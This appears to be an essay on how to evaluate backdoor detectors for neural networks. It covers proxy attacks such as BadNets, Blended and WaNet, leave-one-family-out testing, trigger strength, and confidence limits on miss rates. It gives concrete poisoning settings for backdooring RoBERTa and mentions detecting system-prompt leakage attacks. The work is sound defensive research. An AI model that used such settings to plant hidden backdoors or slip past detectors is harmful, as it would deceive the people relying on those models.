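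Nearly all the papers came from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the full-size collection with 1,000 classes. A typical paper used between one and five attacks, most often BadNets and Blended. By Abad and colleagues' dating, the newest of the five most popular attacks, SIG, is from 2021. (The 2021 paper they cite for it is about a detector, so the attack may be older.)

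Only 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to evade it. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. Pichler and colleagues had already complained that almost no papers on defences report a false positive rate for clean models.

Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences (16 according to the abstract) against five attacks, on three datasets and four network architectures. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and also trained networks without any attack. This came to more than 3,000 experiments and 170 days of computing. They kept every defence at its default settings, because the original papers rarely explain how to choose settings for an unknown attack.

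The results depended heavily on the dataset. Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, where it kept average accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 2%. On CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy to between 9% and 13%, and the triggers still worked on 8% to 68% of images, depending on the poisoning rate. BaDExpert, which had done well on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, left average attack success on CIFAR-100 at 67% to 99%.

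Some defences also made clean models much less accurate. AIBD reduced the average accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 networks from 80% to 3.6%. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are.

They make eleven recommendations. The most important for a detector are to choose attacks and datasets for variety rather than number, include an adaptive attacker, test on clean models, and repeat each run and report the spread. They also recommend including simple attacks in every test, since a defence that works against hard attacks can fail on easy ones. For example, a defence called compatibility clustering left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

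### Fixing the claim and the threshold

Before running any attack, the evaluator should write down which threats the detector is meant to catch, for example "any fixed patch covering up to 2% of the image". The evaluator can then set the threshold on clean data and check the false positive rate on separate clean data.

The clean models used to test a model-level detector should include some mediocre ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, describes false positives as a major problem throughout. Detectors often flagged clean models that were bad at recognising some class. Adversarial examples caused similar confusion, because a patch that fools a clean model looks much like a trigger.

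The organisers therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial attacks. This makes it clearer whether a detector is responding to a backdoor, but it probably also makes the test easier than real use, where a buyer's clean model may be neither accurate nor resistant.

### Choosing proxies that differ in kind

Dunnett and colleagues classify triggers by how much of the image they cover, whether they stay the same from image to image, and how they change the pixels. Blended, SIG and LF are the same kind of attack under this scheme, since each adds a fixed pattern to the whole image. Testing a detector on all three therefore covers less variety than testing it on Blended and a patch trigger.

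The next table extends the scheme to adversarial perturbations and to triggers that depend on meaning:

| Proxy | Part of the input affected | Same for every input? | How it changes the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD | All of it | No | Adds a small perturbation |
| Patch (BadNets) | A small area | Yes | Replaces pixels |
| Blended picture | All of it | Yes | Adds a faint pattern |
| Warping (WaNet) | All of it | No | Shifts pixels slightly |
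| Contextual trigger | Depends on the content | No | May add nothing recognisable |

FGSM takes little compute, so the evaluator can run it at several values of ε, but should report these results separately from the backdoor results because they measure detection of adversarial examples.

### Leaving one family out

Testing on varied attacks helps less if the evaluator has tuned the detector on all of them. One remedy is to leave out one family of attacks at a time. With four families, such as patches, blended pictures, warping and contextual triggers, the evaluator tunes the detector on three, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each has been left out once. Comparing these results with those from tuning on all four shows how much worse the detector performs on an unfamiliar family.

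*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses this procedure for a different problem, catching prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. In each round, the researchers kept one of four attack families out of both training and validation. Their detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.9% of attacks from one left-out family and all attacks from the other three, with no false positives.

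The held-out attack family must also be kept out of validation, because choosing a layer, penalty weight or stopping point can fit the detector to that attack. AdvGuard's near-perfect results could mean that it generalises very well or that the four families resemble one another. Evaluators should therefore group attacks by how they work, since leaving out SIG but keeping Blended still exposes the detector to a very similar attack.

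Researchers can still adapt a detector to a test by trying many versions and publishing the best. TrojAI guarded against this by keeping the test models secret. Teams submitted their software, and the organisers ran it on a machine without internet access. Reese and colleagues explain that giving teams the test models would have let people solve the problem by hand. The organisers also ran each submission on the public training models, so that a large gap between the two scores would reveal overfitting. A small laboratory could do something similar by asking a colleague to plant the final set of backdoors.

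### Varying the strength

Each planted backdoor should come in several strengths, since training intensity alone took one detector from 100% to zero. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* gives settings that an evaluator could use as a starting point:

| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Attack success reaches 70% |
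| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Attack success reaches 70% |
| Heavy | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

These values are for RoBERTa-Base, and other models would need their own.

The visibility of the trigger matters too. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that enlarging a trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the success of most attacks by less than 10%. Transparency had a much greater effect, and most attacks lost much of their success once it exceeded 0.6. An evaluator who varied only the size could end up with several backdoors of almost the same strength.

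### Checking that the attack works

A weak proxy is useful, but one that never changes the model's output tests nothing. Abad and colleagues published the success rates of their attacks before any defence. These are the averages for ResNet-18:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 97.4% | 79.7% |
| Blended | 100% | 51.2% | 84.7% |
| WaNet | 56.4% | 47.9% | 49.0% |
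| AdvDoor | 5.9% | 99.2% | 0.02% |
| Narcissus | 0.07% | 84.0% | 0.72% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus worked on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on the other two datasets. A defence that reported 0.02% attack success against AdvDoor on ImageNet-1K would have achieved nothing, because the attack barely worked there anyway, and a detector that judged such a model clean should hardly be counted as having missed a backdoor. For this reason, Abad and colleagues left some ineffective attacks out of their comparisons.

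*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a strict filter of this kind. Its models find and label objects in images, and the researchers score them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. They keep a backdoored model only if it scores above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones.

Testing a detector only on backdoors that work reliably leaves out the weak ones, which can be harder to detect, as they were for STRIP. It is better to keep backdoors that work only part of the time and report them as a separate group.

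Checking success also means training more models than the test will use. TrojAI produced 19,264 models for its datasets, about half of them with backdoors. It left out another 28,235, some because they were surplus and others because they missed the accuracy requirements.

### Reporting every result

Pang and colleagues tested two input-level detectors on eight attacks, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. One was STRIP. The other, NEO, covers parts of the image with a blocker and looks for a position where this changes the prediction. They caught the following shares of triggered images:

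| Attack | STRIP | NEO |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 7% | 29% |
| TrojanNN (pattern that activates chosen neurons) | 13% | 23% |
| Reflection Backdoor (imitates a reflection) | 34% | 29% |
| Targeted Backdoor (patch in a random position) | 27% | 36% |
| Latent Backdoor (built to survive further training) | 91% | 29% |
| ESB (extra module that recognises the trigger) | 10% | 64% |
| ABE (trained to hide the trigger's features) | 7% | 28% |
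| IMC (trigger and model optimised together) | 99% | 29% |
| Mean | 36% | 33% |
| Worst | 7% | 23% |

STRIP has the higher mean, but only because it does very well against two attacks. NEO does better against five of the eight attacks, and its worst result is much higher. STRIP's 7% is barely above its false positive rate, so it was almost useless against BadNets and ABE. Gao and colleagues had reported about 98% for STRIP against a small patch on MNIST, so even a familiar kind of trigger needs testing on more than one dataset.

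The hardest attack also differs between detectors. IMC was the easiest of the eight attacks for STRIP to detect, but Neural Cleanse gave it an average anomaly index of 1.66, below the usual detection cut-off of 2. An evaluator therefore can't pick one attack in advance as the worst case.

### What a larger sample can and cannot buy

Suppose a detector catches all 100 inputs in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%. For n trials without a miss, the upper limit is

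1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large:

| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Model-level tests often fall in the top rows of this table. Abad and colleagues tested detection on ten poisoned models, and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* uses 18 for each combination of attack, dataset and architecture. A detector that catches all ten poisoned models in a test could still miss one in four in general.

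Three misses in 100 trials raise the limit to about 7.6%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the limits for five attacks all hold needs a stricter calculation, which gives a limit of 4.5% for each attack with no misses in 100 trials.

Independence is easy to overestimate. Pang and colleagues used ten models for each attack and 100 triggered inputs for each model. That gives 1,000 results, but a detector that fails on one input to a model will often fail on the others too. If the results from one model have a correlation of ρ, then n results with m per model are worth about

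n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 results are worth about 92. More images per model would barely help, whereas more models would.

The limit on the miss rate applies only to the attack used in the test, planted in the same way in the same kind of model. Catching all of 10,000 FGSM examples would put the detector's miss rate on similar examples below 0.03%, but the detector could still miss every image with a warping trigger.

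### Two reports of the same test

Suppose a laboratory has tested an invented input-level detector, D, and announces:

> D catches 97% of backdoor attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, without any knowledge of the trigger.

The 97% comes from FGSM examples on networks without a backdoor. A fuller statement might read:

The evaluators set D's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. D flagged 52 of 1,000 other clean images. They then planted three kinds of backdoor, each in ten networks, and tested D on 100 images per network that successfully activated the backdoor. D caught 910 of the 1,000 images with a patch trigger, 640 of the 1,000 with a blended-picture trigger and 120 of the 1,000 with a warping trigger. On the worst network, which had a warping trigger, it caught 2 of 100. The evaluators had chosen D's layer using patches and FGSM examples,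 but no blended or warped images. D also caught 970 of 1,000 successful FGSM examples (ε = 8/255) on clean networks. The test did not include contextual triggers or an attacker who knew how D works.

The second statement shows that D is fairly good at catching patches and almost useless against warping, which the mean over the three backdoors, 56%, would have hidden. It also shows that the patch result may overstate how well D detects patches, because the layer was chosen partly using patches.

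### Can any list of proxies be long enough?

The real trigger may be one that nobody thought of, however many proxies the evaluator tries. Attackers don't pick triggers at random from the evaluator's list, and if they can read it, they have good reason to choose something else. A detector's average performance on the proxies therefore doesn't estimate its chance of catching the next attack. The impossibility proof by Pichler and colleagues strengthens this objection, because it means that no amount of testing can support a claim that a detector catches every backdoor.

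The objection is correct about tests that a detector passes, but not about tests it fails, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim. If a detector is supposed to catch any small fixed patch but misses a white square in the corner, the evaluator has found a weakness, whatever trigger the attacker eventually uses.

Failure on a proxy attack counts against a detector only if the proxy falls within the threat that the detector claims to cover. If a detector claims to detect only patch triggers, missing a warped image does not refute that claim. Similarly, STRIP would probably miss most FGSM examples, but this would not make it a worse backdoor detector, because an FGSM example contains no trigger.

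Narrowing the claim also makes the problem easier to solve. Pichler and colleagues show this with a detector that is given both the clean distribution and the backdoored one. If these differ by a total variation distance of 0.9, and the attacker has replaced all the training data, the detector needs only one training example for an average error of 5%. A detector that must handle every possible attack on MNIST-sized images needs more than 10⁹⁴³ examples. Real detectors lie between these extremes, since their designers usually know roughly what a trigger might look like.

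A developer could keep any test from counting against a detector by narrowing the claim about what it detects after every failure. For example, if a detector for "small patches" missed a white square, the developer could call it a detector for "small coloured patches". To prevent this, the evaluator has to write the claim down before the first attack.
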